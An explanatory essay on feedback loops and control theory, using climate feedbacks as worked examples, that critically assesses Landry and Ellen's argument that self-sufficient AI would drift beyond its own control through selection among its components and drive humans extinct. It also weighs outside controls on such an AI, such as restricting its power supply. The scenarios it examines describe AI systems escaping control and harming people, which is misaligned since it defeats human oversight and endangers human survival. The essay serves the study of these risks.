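# Runaway feedback among interacting AI components and the limits of control

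## What feedback, control and runaway growth mean

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and changes what happens there next. For example, when warm air melts snow, the darker ground underneath absorbs more sunlight and warms the air further. In some loops, each change causes a larger one, and this runaway growth continues until something outside the loop stops it or a resource runs out. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about AI safety, argue that the parts of a self-sustaining AI would form a loop of this kind, whose growth the AI itself could not control.

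The concepts needed to judge such a claim are older than AI. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, traces the formal idea of feedback to the engineer Harold Black, who in 1927 was trying to cancel distortion in telephone relays. Climate scientists later adopted the idea and quantified feedbacks for the whole planet, so many of the worked examples below concern the climate.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

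In a reinforcing loop, a change feeds back in the same direction, while in a balancing loop it feeds back in the opposite direction and counteracts itself. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, without implying that the result is good or bad. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change. With a gain of 0.5, a change of 1 becomes 0.5 after one trip and 0.25 after two, and eventually dies out. With a gain of 1.5, the change grows on each trip.

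A loudspeaker squeals when the loop gain rises above one. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes the path from the speakers to the microphone, through the amplifier and back to the speakers. At a low volume setting each echo is fainter than the one before, but raising the volume far enough makes each echo louder, even with the same room and equipment. The squeal soon stops growing because the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

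### Control, with a thermostat as the example

Control is the deliberate use of feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction* describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. A household thermostat has all three. The owner sets a reference value, say 18 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the controller compares it with the reference. If the room is too cold, the controller turns on the furnace. Once the room warms to slightly above 18 °C, the controller turns the furnace off. The room then cools to slightly below 18 °C, and the cycle repeats.

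A disturbance is anything from outside the loop that pushes the temperature away from the reference, such as a cold night or an open door. The room never stays at exactly 18 °C, but it returns close to that temperature after every ordinary disturbance, which makes 18 °C a stable state.

Feedback of this sort can be very effective. The Pearson chapter works through a car that loses 5 miles per hour on a slight hill when the throttle stays fixed. Add a controller that reads the speedometer, with a gain of 100 round the balancing loop, and the same hill costs about 0.05 miles per hour. (A gain far above one does no harm here because the loop opposes the change and, in this simplified car, acts at once.)

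Control in these examples depends on two conditions. The furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year, or the temperature will fall whatever the controller does. The sensor must also measure what needs controlling, because the loop corrects nothing else. A thermostat next to a lit fireplace, for example, leaves the study cold. The same textbook retells the story of a supervisor at a nitroglycerin factory who found a new worker holding a thermometer under the cold tap because he had been told to keep the reading below 300 degrees.

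### The loop in one line

A single equation is enough to show most of what can happen:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − u(t) + d(t)

Here x is the deviation from the reference value and t counts the steps. The gain a is how much of the present deviation carries over to the next step, u is the correction and d is the disturbance. If one disturbance pushes x to 1 and no further disturbance or correction follows, each step multiplies x by a.

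| Step | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 3.375 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 57.7 |

With a = 0.5, the system recovers on its own. With a = 1, it stays wherever the last push left it, so small pushes in one direction add up. With a = 1.5, it runs away, and a smaller first push only delays the growth. Even a deviation of 0.001 passes 1 at the eighteenth step.

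A system with a gain above one can still be controlled. When a = 1.5, a correction equal to half of x at every step keeps the deviation constant, and a somewhat larger correction shrinks it. The Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over as soon as its controller switches off, works on this principle. The correction must be fast, strong enough, and based on a good measurement of x.

Speed matters because of delay, the time between a change and its correction. If a = 1 and the correction equals the whole deviation, u(t) = x(t), then x goes from 1 to 0 in a single step. If the controller instead uses a measurement that is one step old, so that u(t) = x(t−1), then x runs 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on without end. The correction is as strong as before, but it arrives after the deviation has changed, and a stronger one makes the swings grow. Engineers therefore cannot eliminate every error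 just by raising the gain of a balancing loop.

### The feedback formula

Many disturbances persist. Carbon dioxide, for example, keeps trapping heat after it enters the air. If the disturbance d is 1 at every step and a is 0.5, x rises from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, because each trip around the loop adds half as much as the one before.

The general rule follows from this. Write f, the feedback factor, for the fraction of a response that comes back as a further push. The total response is the initial one multiplied by 1 + f + f² + f³ and so on, and for any f between 0 and 1 that sum comes to

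total = initial / (1 − f)

After N terms, the total is the initial response times (1 − f^N)/(1 − f). *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) uses a matrix version of this expression to follow energy through the layers of the atmosphere, cycle by cycle.

Roe puts the direct warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.2 to 1.3 °C. That is how much the planet would have to warm to radiate the extra energy away if nothing else changed. But warming causes other changes. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. At f = 0.6, the initial 1.2 °C leads to a further 0.72 °C, then 0.43, then 0.26, and the total approaches 1.2/0.4, or 3 °C. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) reached the same best estimate in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, written for the Intergovernmental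 Panel on Climate Change, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The range extends further above 3 °C than below it because raising f by 0.1 changes the warming more than lowering it by 0.1. An f of 0.7 gives 4 °C, while an f of 0.5 gives 2.4 °C.

Feedback factors add, so two loops together can amplify a response by more than the product of their separate effects. Roe gives the example of one loop that would multiply a response by 1.5 on its own and another that would double it. Together they multiply it by six, because the amplification is 1/(1 − f), where f is the sum of the feedback factors. Here the factors are 1/3 and 1/2, which leaves a denominator of 1/6.

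The ice-albedo feedback, the loop that runs through melting snow and ice, behaves this way (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects). Its factor is about 0.11 on the central estimates of Forster and colleagues. Alone, it would add about 0.15 °C to the direct warming, but on top of the water-vapour and cloud feedbacks it adds about 0.8 °C. So in a system with many interacting parts, loops that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, as when two loops with a factor of 0.6 each sum to more than one.

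### What happens when the factor reaches one

The multiplier rises steeply with f, from 10 at f = 0.9 to 100 at f = 0.99. At f = 1 the formula divides by zero, and at f = 1.5 it gives −2, which would mean that heating the planet made it colder. According to Roe, the formula fails because its derivation assumes that a new balance exists nearby, and from f = 1 onwards the processes that restore balance can no longer keep up with the amplification. The infinite answer is a mathematical artifact of treating f as a constant. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) shows that the extreme sensitivity near f = 1 disappears from models in which the strength of the feedback varies with temperature. We can therefore infer from an f of one or more that the system will leave its present state, but not how far it will go.

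The ice-albedo feedback can reach that point in a cooling world. Ice spreads, reflects more sunlight and cools the planet, which lets more ice form. Beyond a certain extent, each advance causes a larger one until there is nothing left to freeze. In the climate model used in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), this runaway to a "snowball Earth" begins when heating falls by 10 to 20 watts per square metre. For comparison, doubling carbon dioxide increases heating by about 4 watts per square metre.

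This is also an example of a tipping point, a level of pressure beyond which a system moves by itself to a different stable state. Removing the pressure may not restore the old state.

The runaway greenhouse, at the hot end, is often misunderstood. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, stress that it is more than a stronger form of ordinary water-vapour feedback. A planet normally has a strong balancing loop because a warmer surface sends more heat to space. In a very steamy atmosphere, though, the escaping heat comes from a high layer whose temperature no longer depends on the surface. Further warming adds vapour at the bottom without changing that layer, so the outgoing heat stops rising.

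Published estimates of this ceiling for a planet of Earth's mass range from 280 to 310 watts per square metre, according to *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026). Earth now emits about 239. A planet that absorbs more than the ceiling keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated and its surface is near 1,400 kelvin, hot enough to radiate at wavelengths that pass through water vapour. Goldblatt and Watson think this happened to Venus and will happen to Earth in around two billion years, as the Sun brightens. They think added carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause it, but they do not rule out a shift to a climate much warmer than today's.

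The climate case is relevant to other systems because the runaway begins when a balancing effect fails. The feedback factor is the ratio of reinforcing to balancing effects, so it can reach one either because the reinforcing effects grow or because the balancing effects stop responding.

### Why most reinforcing loops end in a new balance

Roe calls it a common misconception that positive feedback automatically means runaway feedback. Most reinforcing loops have a gain below one and settle by themselves, as today's climate does. Loops that do run away eventually use up something they depend on, such as ice or ocean, or push the system into a range where another process grows strong enough to halt them.

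However, the gain may not fall in time. Forster and colleagues report that in most climate models the ice-albedo feedback weakens as snow and ice disappear, while the water-vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen by a larger amount. The new balance may also be intolerable, since a planet can be in balance at 1,400 kelvin. For people living inside a runaway loop, it is most useful to know where the loop stops and whether they can survive there.

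### Loops inside an AI system and loops around it

A component is any part of an AI system, whether code or hardware, that can be copied, replaced or connected in a new way. Components can take part in two kinds of loop that are easy to confuse. In an internal control loop, the AI system itself senses, compares what it senses with a reference, and corrects the difference. In an external feedback loop, components affect their surroundings, which in turn affect which components exist and how many there are.

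*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) using the example of software that picks videos for an app. The software runs an internal control loop in which it suggests a video, records how long the user watches as its sensor reading, and adjusts its next suggestion to lengthen the viewing.

The suggestions also have effects outside the software, as viewers' habits shift and video makers produce more of whatever the app promotes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term exogenous feedback for such a shift of the whole domain in response to a deployed system. If the company then trains new versions on the altered viewing records and keeps only the one that holds viewers longest, it completes a feedback loop in which the use of the app's outputs changes which systems get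 built. Keeping that version is a case of selection, the process by which variants that are kept or copied more often become more common.

The internal loop may work flawlessly throughout, because watch time doesn't measure anything about next year's software. As with the thermometer under the tap, the loop's measurement misses what matters, though here nobody is cheating.

An external loop does not always run away either. If each copy in use leads on average to half a further copy, the total levels off at twice the initial number. If each leads to one and a half further copies, the number grows until money, chips or customers run short. The software has no sensor for any of this, but the company can count the copies, set a limit and stop making more. The company then acts as a controller from outside the software.

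## The claim that AI components would outrun their own control

Landry and Ellen's argument concerns AI that runs, repairs and rebuilds itself without human help. Nobody has built such a system. They argue that the side effects of its parts would gradually change the Earth to suit machines, even if its designers had given it harmless goals. Landry worked out the reasoning, and Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, restates it in terms that AI safety researchers know. The fullest restatement is Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023), and *The convergent dynamic we missed* is an excerpt from it.

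### What the authors mean by AGI, control and safety

Ellen uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean "self-sufficient learning machinery", whereas people usually use the term for an AI that can do most human mental work. Self-sufficient learning machinery can operate, maintain and produce its own parts without further contact with humans or other living things. It learns by adjusting those parts to get better results in many domains, and is made of hard, artificial materials instead of soft tissue. A company that automated every step from mining to chip-making would qualify, but a chatbot in a data centre that people build and repair would not. "Self-sufficient AI" is a clearer name, because the argument depends more on independence from people than on intelligence.

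Ellen borrows a standard definition of control, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach A's goal states. He breaks the control loop into five steps for an AI that has to control its own effects on the world.

1. Detect conditions through sensors.
2. Model the surroundings from those readings.
3. Simulate how effects will spread through the surroundings.
4. Compare the expected effects with reference values for human safety.
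5. Correct the effects through actuators, then return to detection.

A thermostat only detects, compares and corrects. An AI with worldwide effects would also need to model and simulate, because it might be too late to correct some effects by the time a sensor registered them.

*Limits to Control*, a page of definitions for this line of research, equates safety with surroundings in which humans can survive, so a world in which people survived in misery would count as safe. "Long term" means forever in theory, but in practice *Limits to Control* gives a period of hundreds of years, and an earlier set of definitions, *fundamental controllability limits*, gives more than a thousand.

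The period matters because almost any risk that persists long enough becomes nearly certain to occur. A catastrophe with a 0.01% chance each year has about a 5% chance of happening within 500 years and a 99% chance within 50,000. A claim about "forever" can therefore be true even if the danger is small in any one century.

### The argument in four steps

In both texts, Ellen summarises the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

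1. Control is incomplete. No built-in method of detection and correction can constrain most of the effects that an AI's interacting components have on their surroundings.
2. Some of the uncontrolled effects feed back. They help to maintain or multiply the hardware that caused them, and no internal control loop could correct these external feedback loops.
3. These effects supply conditions that the components need, and those conditions conflict with what people need to survive.
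4. A self-sufficient AI that continues to exist will therefore necessarily cause the extinction of all humans.

The loop begins because every part eventually wears out. The AI must keep making new ones, which takes mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. The parts also vary, because the AI learns new code, makes slightly different hardware and connects old parts in new ways. If a variant's side effects happen to help it last longer or multiply faster, it becomes more common. Landry and Ellen call the long-run result substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the AI runs on.

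For example, the software that ventilates the AI's factories might come in two versions, each common in a different region. One version happens to dry the air for miles around, which slows corrosion in all the factories nearby. Those factories last longer, so they build more new factories and copy their ventilation software into them. After many generations, most factories run the drying version, and the land around them is too dry for crops. Nobody planned this, and the AI may have no sensor that would reveal the link between its ventilation software and the failed harvests.

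It is easy to accept that control is incomplete, since no thermostat keeps a room at exactly 18 °C. Ellen also argues that the gaps multiply from step to step. If each of the five steps handles 90% of the relevant effects, the whole loop handles 0.9⁵, or 59%. But the loop repeats, and if it misses effects at random, five passes leave only about 1% of the effects uncorrected. The argument therefore depends on the loop missing the same effects every time because no sensor covers them, so that further passes don't help.

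The claim also requires that the AI miss changes that matter to people. A controller does not have to trace every effect to its cause. A thermostat warms a room without detecting which window is open, and an AI could likewise monitor the air, water and soil that people depend on and correct any harmful change. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but replies that "innumerable" other conditions would be involved, most of them beyond the AI's built-in detection and correction. Whether a manageable set of measurements could cover what people need is an empirical question, and he offers no count or example to answer it.

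### Selection from outside and planning from inside

AI safety researchers more often discuss instrumental convergence, the tendency of planners with very different goals to seek the same means. For instance, an AI might try to acquire more computing hardware, whatever its goal, to simulate the results of its plans more accurately. The AI represents a goal internally, works out that more hardware would help achieve it, and acts on that conclusion.

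Substrate-needs convergence requires no plan. Components that happen to bring about favourable conditions remain and multiply, while others disappear. Ellen compares this to small dinosaurs whose hair-like projections became feathers. No dinosaur had an incentive to grow feathers, and a component's "need" is likewise only a physical condition it could not exist without.

This affects which safety measures could work. An AI with the right goals would be safe if the danger came only from planning, but those goals might not help against selection, because components could change in ways that the AI never noticed. Ellen illustrates this with toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The parasite changes the rat's behavior even though the rat is far more capable.

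Ellen points out that his own analogy is flawed, because the parasite harms the rat, whereas a variant component might help the rest of the AI spread. A safety system that removed such variants would slow the AI's growth, so he expects selection to eliminate the safety system.

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* objected that an AI with goals compatible with ours would notice the danger and avoid it. It could move to biological computing, have many copies of itself check one another for corruption, put its industry on other planets, or shut itself down, and only one of these would have to work. Ellen answered that an AI made of living tissue would no longer be artificial, and that methods for repairing a flipped bit do not extend to more ambiguous errors. He also said the commenter was assuming the AI would keep its goals, which is the point in dispute.

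The reply about goals is partly persuasive, since an AI would have to act before its goals drifted. The reply about living tissue only narrows the claim. If an AI could avoid the problem by changing its material or by stopping in time, extinction would follow only from AIs that persist as hardware. Ellen states the claim in this conditional form.

### Landry's estimate of less than 500 years

Carbon-based life took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction. Landry estimates that selection among the components of a self-sufficient AI would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Ellen gives four reasons for the difference in speed:

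- The first machines would inherit working functions from human technology, whereas the first living things started from nothing.
- Standard hardware can copy code almost instantly, without rearranging much matter.
- Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, while humans take decades to reproduce.
- The Earth is much further from the conditions that machines need than from those that living things need, so machines would change it in larger steps.

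The inherited functions, fast copying and quick manufacture are good reasons to expect faster change than in biology, but they do not establish how much faster. A process that took 3.7 billion years would still take 3,700 years if it ran a million times faster. The distance from machine-friendly conditions could even be a reason to expect a slower process, since a larger change may take longer to complete.

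In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), Ellen repeats that extinction would take "at most hundreds of years". He supports this with the growth of energy use, which he describes as close to exponential over the last thousand years. He writes that if this growth continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But this calculation doesn't involve selection among AI components, so it would apply equally to a civilisation without AI. It also assumes that nothing would slow the growth. Ellen acknowledges that calculating actual rates is beyond him. Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future of technology, planned to work on the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions.

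### Petillo's restatement and premise 5

Will Petillo, another writer on AI safety, restated the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with editing help from Ellen. He takes no position on whether it is true and aims only to show that it is plausible. His version makes explicit that artificial systems would have a competitive advantage over living ones, and that some newly learned or assembled parts of the AI would act in more growth-oriented ways than the AI intended. He compares such parts to cancerous cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, though some resist and kill the body. He leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse than an immune system.

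The argument then depends on Petillo's premise 5, that an AI would need more control than any system of any type can have to keep its parts working towards their original goals against the constant push of selection. Petillo calls this a difference in kind, so a more intelligent AI could not close the gap. He writes that proving the premise is beyond the scope of his summary. Ellen and at least one sceptical reader agree that this premise is the main point of disagreement.

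To make premise 5 intuitive, Petillo contrasts a gas with three bodies that orbit one another. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure. With the three bodies, small errors in the starting positions grow exponentially and ruin long-range forecasts. He argues that if the world is more like the three bodies, an AI could not foresee the results of its actions well enough to control them.

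But unpredictability alone does not make a system uncontrollable. A Segway's controller cannot predict every bump and gust of the next hour, but it keeps the vehicle upright by measuring and correcting the tilt many times a second.

Premise 5 also compares two amounts of control without giving a way to measure either. The simple loop with a gain of 1.5 had an exact threshold for the correction it needed, but nobody has given a similar figure for a self-sufficient AI. Ellen argues for the inequality on the grounds that selection acts on every physical effect of the components, while control acts only on those that the AI can detect, model and correct. This shows that selection acts on more effects than control does, but not that it is too strong for control to counteract.

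Several readers made the more practical objection that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that small errors do not always build up. Petillo responded by distinguishing two kinds of control. In wide-to-narrow control, a designer surveys a whole domain, chooses a goal and builds something that comes close to achieving it. In narrow-to-wide control, the designer attends to a small part of the world, but the product has much wider consequences, some of which influence what the designer builds next.

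Petillo uses the jet plane as an example. Engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, which is a wide-to-narrow problem. They have done far less about the harm air travel does to the rest of society or about the direction in which jet technology develops, including its military uses. Petillo thinks the low failure rates come from the first kind of work and are weak evidence about the second. This is a fair reply to the objection, but by his own account engineers have put comparatively little effort into the wider problem, so the example cannot show that it is unsolvable.

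In the comments under *why stop ai is barricading openai*, a post about the protest group Stop AI, a critic asked why failures would build up until people died, when failures in today's chip factories do not. Ellen answered that these factories depend on people, so a factory that killed too many of its workers, or harmed too many of the people who supply it, could not keep running. Ellen argued that a self-sufficient AI would be restrained only by its own control mechanisms.

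This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case. Dependence on people works as a balancing loop, and losing such a loop can start a runaway, as in the runaway greenhouse effect. But removing one balancing loop leads to a runaway only if the remaining ones are too weak, so the argument again depends on premise 5.

### The 2025 version

Ellen's later writing replaces AGI with "fully autonomous AI", which means much the same. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, he describes evolution as a loop in which code causes effects in the world and those effects change the code. "Code" here covers any stable arrangement the hardware stores, down to small physical differences between chips. A program that inspected only the software would miss much of this variation.

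He also argues that such evolution need not be slow or depend on random errors. The AI's own learning would keep supplying new variants, and machines could copy them to one another without waiting for new hardware. He writes that anyone who denies evolution would occur has to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. This is a good argument that some selection would occur, but it does not establish how strong the selection would be or whether it would favour harmful variants over harmless ones.

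In the 2025 text, Ellen also argues that a controller could keep up with a fully autonomous AI only by becoming one or merging with one. It would then need a controller of its own, and so on without end. This regress does not arise if a simpler system can keep the AI within limits, for example by restricting its power supply. Ellen would presumably reply that a simpler system could not detect the harm in time, but that is premise 5 again and needs separate support.

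Ellen would accept less than perfect safety if someone could soundly guarantee an acceptably low chance of human extinction over about 500 years. He also doubts that anyone could build a fully autonomous AI in the next few years, because getting so many machines to work without people would take a lot of experimentation.

### The dispute over the proof

Ellen compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries before physics ruled it out. To show that safe AGI is also impossible, he proposes defining the terms, stating the physical and logical rules that must hold, and deriving a contradiction between "control AGI" and "stay safe". *The Control Problem* covers the definitions and an informal outline. Ellen left out the formal reasoning for brevity, but he says Landry has written it in a formal analytical notation that is not mathematics.

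When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked for a link to the proof of premise 5, Ellen replied by asking whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar notation, and said that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument. In his experience, they usually failed to understand it unless they spent at least a fifth as much time on it as he spent explaining it.

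Readers ask for a standard formal statement so that anyone with the right training can check each step without the author's help. Landry's work is difficult to check this way. The critic in the Stop AI comments said that readers would have to understand Landry's 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, to follow the work to his satisfaction, and objected to his unusual use of words such as "proof". The critic called the core arguments "crankery", meaning work that imitates serious research, and quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's conclusion that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

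Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, and that he and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead. He said that Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project. He also pointed to the CAP theorem, a limit on distributed databases that computer scientists disputed for a while before accepting. He asked why Sandberg would be working with Landry on a mathematical model if Landry were a crank. The critic had read the proposal for that model and expected a sound result, but one only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong.

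Neither the insult nor Sandberg's involvement settles whether the argument is correct. But anyone who claims to have derived an impossibility has to present the derivation in a form that others can check. The comparison with the CAP theorem works against Ellen, because computer scientists could examine that result step by step, while the informal versions of Landry's argument state the decisive inequality without deriving it.

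### Necessary extinction or a plausible danger

*The Control Problem* contains two claims of different strength. One, which Ellen calls uncontainability, is that there is no way to establish a sound guarantee that the chance of human extinction will stay below a chosen limit. The other, convergence, is that the chance of extinction must approach certainty over time. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone would be reason enough never to build such an AI.

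The mathematical model that Ellen describes is about uncontainability. If it succeeded, it would show that nobody can guarantee safety, but extinction might still be unlikely. Convergence is a much stronger claim, which requires, among other things, that the yearly risk not fall too quickly. If the chance of extinction were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would stay below 2% forever. An argument for convergence therefore has to rule out every self-sufficient AI that learns to reduce its own risk fast enough.

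Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen at length, accepts a weaker version. He agrees that the physical needs of machines would exert a real pressure, and thinks this ecological view makes the danger more concrete. But he does not accept that the pressure must determine the outcome. Machines could use the rest of the solar system, or form a symbiosis with living things. They could also have a lasting culture of restraint, like that of most Hindus in India, who have long refused to eat cows. He thinks that presenting a plausible scenario as a logical necessity weakens the case for it.

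Ellen answered that people and cows need almost the same surroundings, which is not true of people and machines. He added that restraint would have to be almost universal, because even a small group of machines that stayed on Earth and kept growing could be fatal. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that the outcome is inevitable, because a majority of machines might be able to stop a small group from growing. Ellen also pointed out that restricting AI development would still be justified if control were merely unachievable in practice. I agree, but then the decision depends on estimates of risk rather than on a proof that control is impossible.

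### Four questions for any such loop

The same questions arise for every such feedback loop, whether it runs through machines, ecosystems or markets. Extinction would be inevitable only if the answers were unfavourable for every self-sufficient AI that could persist, but the danger is plausible if they are unfavourable for even one that people might build.

1. Is the loop's gain above one, and what bounds it? If every 100 components lead to 101 in the next replacement cycle, their number doubles in about 70 cycles. If they lead to 99, it slowly shrinks. The bound might be energy, materials or space.
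2. Can a controller sense the change and act in time? The controller could be the AI itself or people outside it. If a harmful change doubles every year and the response takes five years, the controller faces a problem 32 times as large as the one it measured.
3. Do spreading variants outpace their removal? Suppose that the copies of a harmful variant increase by 20% each month. If inspectors then remove 15% of them, the number still grows by 2% a month. If they remove 25%, it falls by 10% a month.
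4. Would the growth make conditions unlivable before something stops it? What matters is whether the air, water and temperature are still within the range that people can survive when the loop levels off.

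## What control theory says a controller needs

Landry and Ellen's first premise is that an AI's built-in control would leave most of its components' effects unconstrained. Engineers and mathematicians have proved several limits on control since the 1940s, and these support the premise. But the argument also requires that control would fail for the particular effects that could kill people. The theorems provide a way to test this claim, because each gives the amount of something, such as information or speed, that a controller needs for a given task.

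### Enough different responses

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a controller needs. Under his law of requisite variety, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

Suppose that disturbances turn a dial to one of eight positions, from 0 to 7, and that the controller can turn it back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 notches. If a disturbance moves the dial to 5, the controller turns it back by 4 and leaves it at 1. If the controller always chooses the best response, the dial ends at 0 or 1. Four responses can therefore reduce eight possibilities to two, but they cannot reduce them to one. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the law in logarithms, as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R), where V(E) is the variety of the surroundings,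 V(R) is that of the regulator and V(E′) is what remains. For the dial, at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit remains, which is two outcomes.

The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the controller responds to them in the same way. Often they don't. For example, a furnace can respond in the same way to heat lost through a window or a wall. Some variety in the outcome may also be harmless. If the machine works equally well with the dial at 0 or 1, the controller doesn't need to hold it at just one of them. So what matters is the number of disturbances that affect what Ashby called an essential variable, such as an animal's body temperature.

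A controller can have enough responses and still fail. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey, lists Ashby's law as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed", so a controller with noisy sensors and slow machinery will do worse than the law allows. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which applies the law to audits of AI agents, adds that an essential variable must be measurable, something must sense it, and a rule must connect the reading to an intervention. A single audit can't meet this standard, because the agents go on producing new behaviour afterwards. The paper calls its use of the law "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and the same caution applies to any use of the law to argue that a self-sufficient AI must fail.

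### A model of what it controls

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true in a strong sense, an AI could control its effects on the Earth only if it contained a faithful model of them. Landry and Ellen think such a model is impossible, because any simulation must be simpler than the world.

The good regulator theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that it applies only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. For example, if two responses would both return a dial to zero, a controller that picks between them at random succeeds as often as one that always picks the same response, but the state of the dial no longer determines the random controller's response. Brcic and Yampolskiy raise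 the more practical problem that the theorem describes the best possible regulator, while a regulator can be good enough without being the best. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that defines good regulation as staying within a range. A thermostat succeeds if it keeps the room between, say, 19 °C and 25 °C. More generally, they call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable states, covering both the regulator and its surroundings, that the two never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from its sensors. However, the beliefs may be trivial. A small heater that never switches off might keep a very well insulated house within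 the range, and its only "belief" would be that conditions are acceptable.

This definition of success suits the question of survival because people need air, water and temperature to stay within a range, but not to stay constant. It also means the model an AI would need depends on how hard its surroundings are to keep in range, not on how complicated they are overall.

### What a measurement is worth

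Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask how much disorder a controller can remove from a system. They measure disorder as entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about the system's state. A fair coin under a cup has one bit. Their bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

A controller that measures a system can remove at most ΔH(open) + I(X;C) of its entropy, where ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without measuring and I(X;C) is the information it gains by measuring. Each bit of information gained therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

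Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't measure the switch's position, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after a flip. With an accurate sensor, it can flip the switch whenever it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0 and one bit of uncertainty is removed. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies only half a bit of information, so the controller can remove only half a bit of uncertainty and the switch ends in the wrong position 11% of the time.

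The bound appears to support Landry and Ellen, because an AI can measure only a tiny part of what happens around it. But Touchette and Lloyd note that the controller in their example would need no measurement if it had an action that forced both states into one. Crude actions like pressing a reset button or cutting the power to a factory work this way, and they need very little information because they have the same result whatever the machines were doing. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) also describes the bound as applying to a single action, and a controller can measure again before the next one.

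Touchette and Lloyd also apply their bound to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow at every step. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, then to hold the system within some interval, the controller has to measure the system's position to within half that interval. Petillo used the example of three bodies in orbit, a chaotic system, to suggest that an AI could not control the results of its actions. Touchette and Lloyd's result shows that a chaotic system can still be controlled, but only if the controller keeps measuring it at a certain rate.

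### How many bits it takes to stop growth

For a large class of systems, the data-rate theorem gives the exact rate of information a controller needs. If a deviation grows by a factor of A at each step, a controller can keep it bounded only if it receives more than log₂ A bits per step. A deviation that doubles at each step requires more than one bit per step. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) reviews the theorem's history.

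For example, suppose the controller knows only that a deviation lies somewhere in an interval 8 units wide. At each step, the controller receives some bits and corrects for what it has learned. The remaining uncertainty then doubles, and a new disturbance adds 1 unit. With one bit, the controller learns which half of the interval the deviation is in, and with two bits it learns which quarter.

| Step | Width with no bits | Width with 1 bit | Width with 2 bits |
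|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 71 | 11 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 287 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 9,215 | 18 | 2.0 |

One bit exactly cancels the doubling but can't offset new disturbances, so the uncertainty slowly grows. With two bits, it settles at 2 units.

Most real systems have many variables that affect one another. A linear system, in which doubling every cause doubles every effect, has independent directions (combinations of variables) that each grow or shrink by their own factor, or gain. The required data rate is the sum of log₂ of the gain over the growing directions. With gains of 2, 1.5 and 0.9, the requirement is 1 + 0.58, or about 1.6 bits per step. The 0.9 direction adds nothing because disturbances in it die out by themselves. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends the result to noisy channels and shows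 that each growing direction has its own requirement for reliable information.

Kostina and Hassibi also show that the data rate must rise without limit as the deviation approaches the smallest value any controller could achieve. In an example they plot, raising the rate from about 1.4 to 4.3 bits per step improves control a great deal, but raising it further makes almost no difference.

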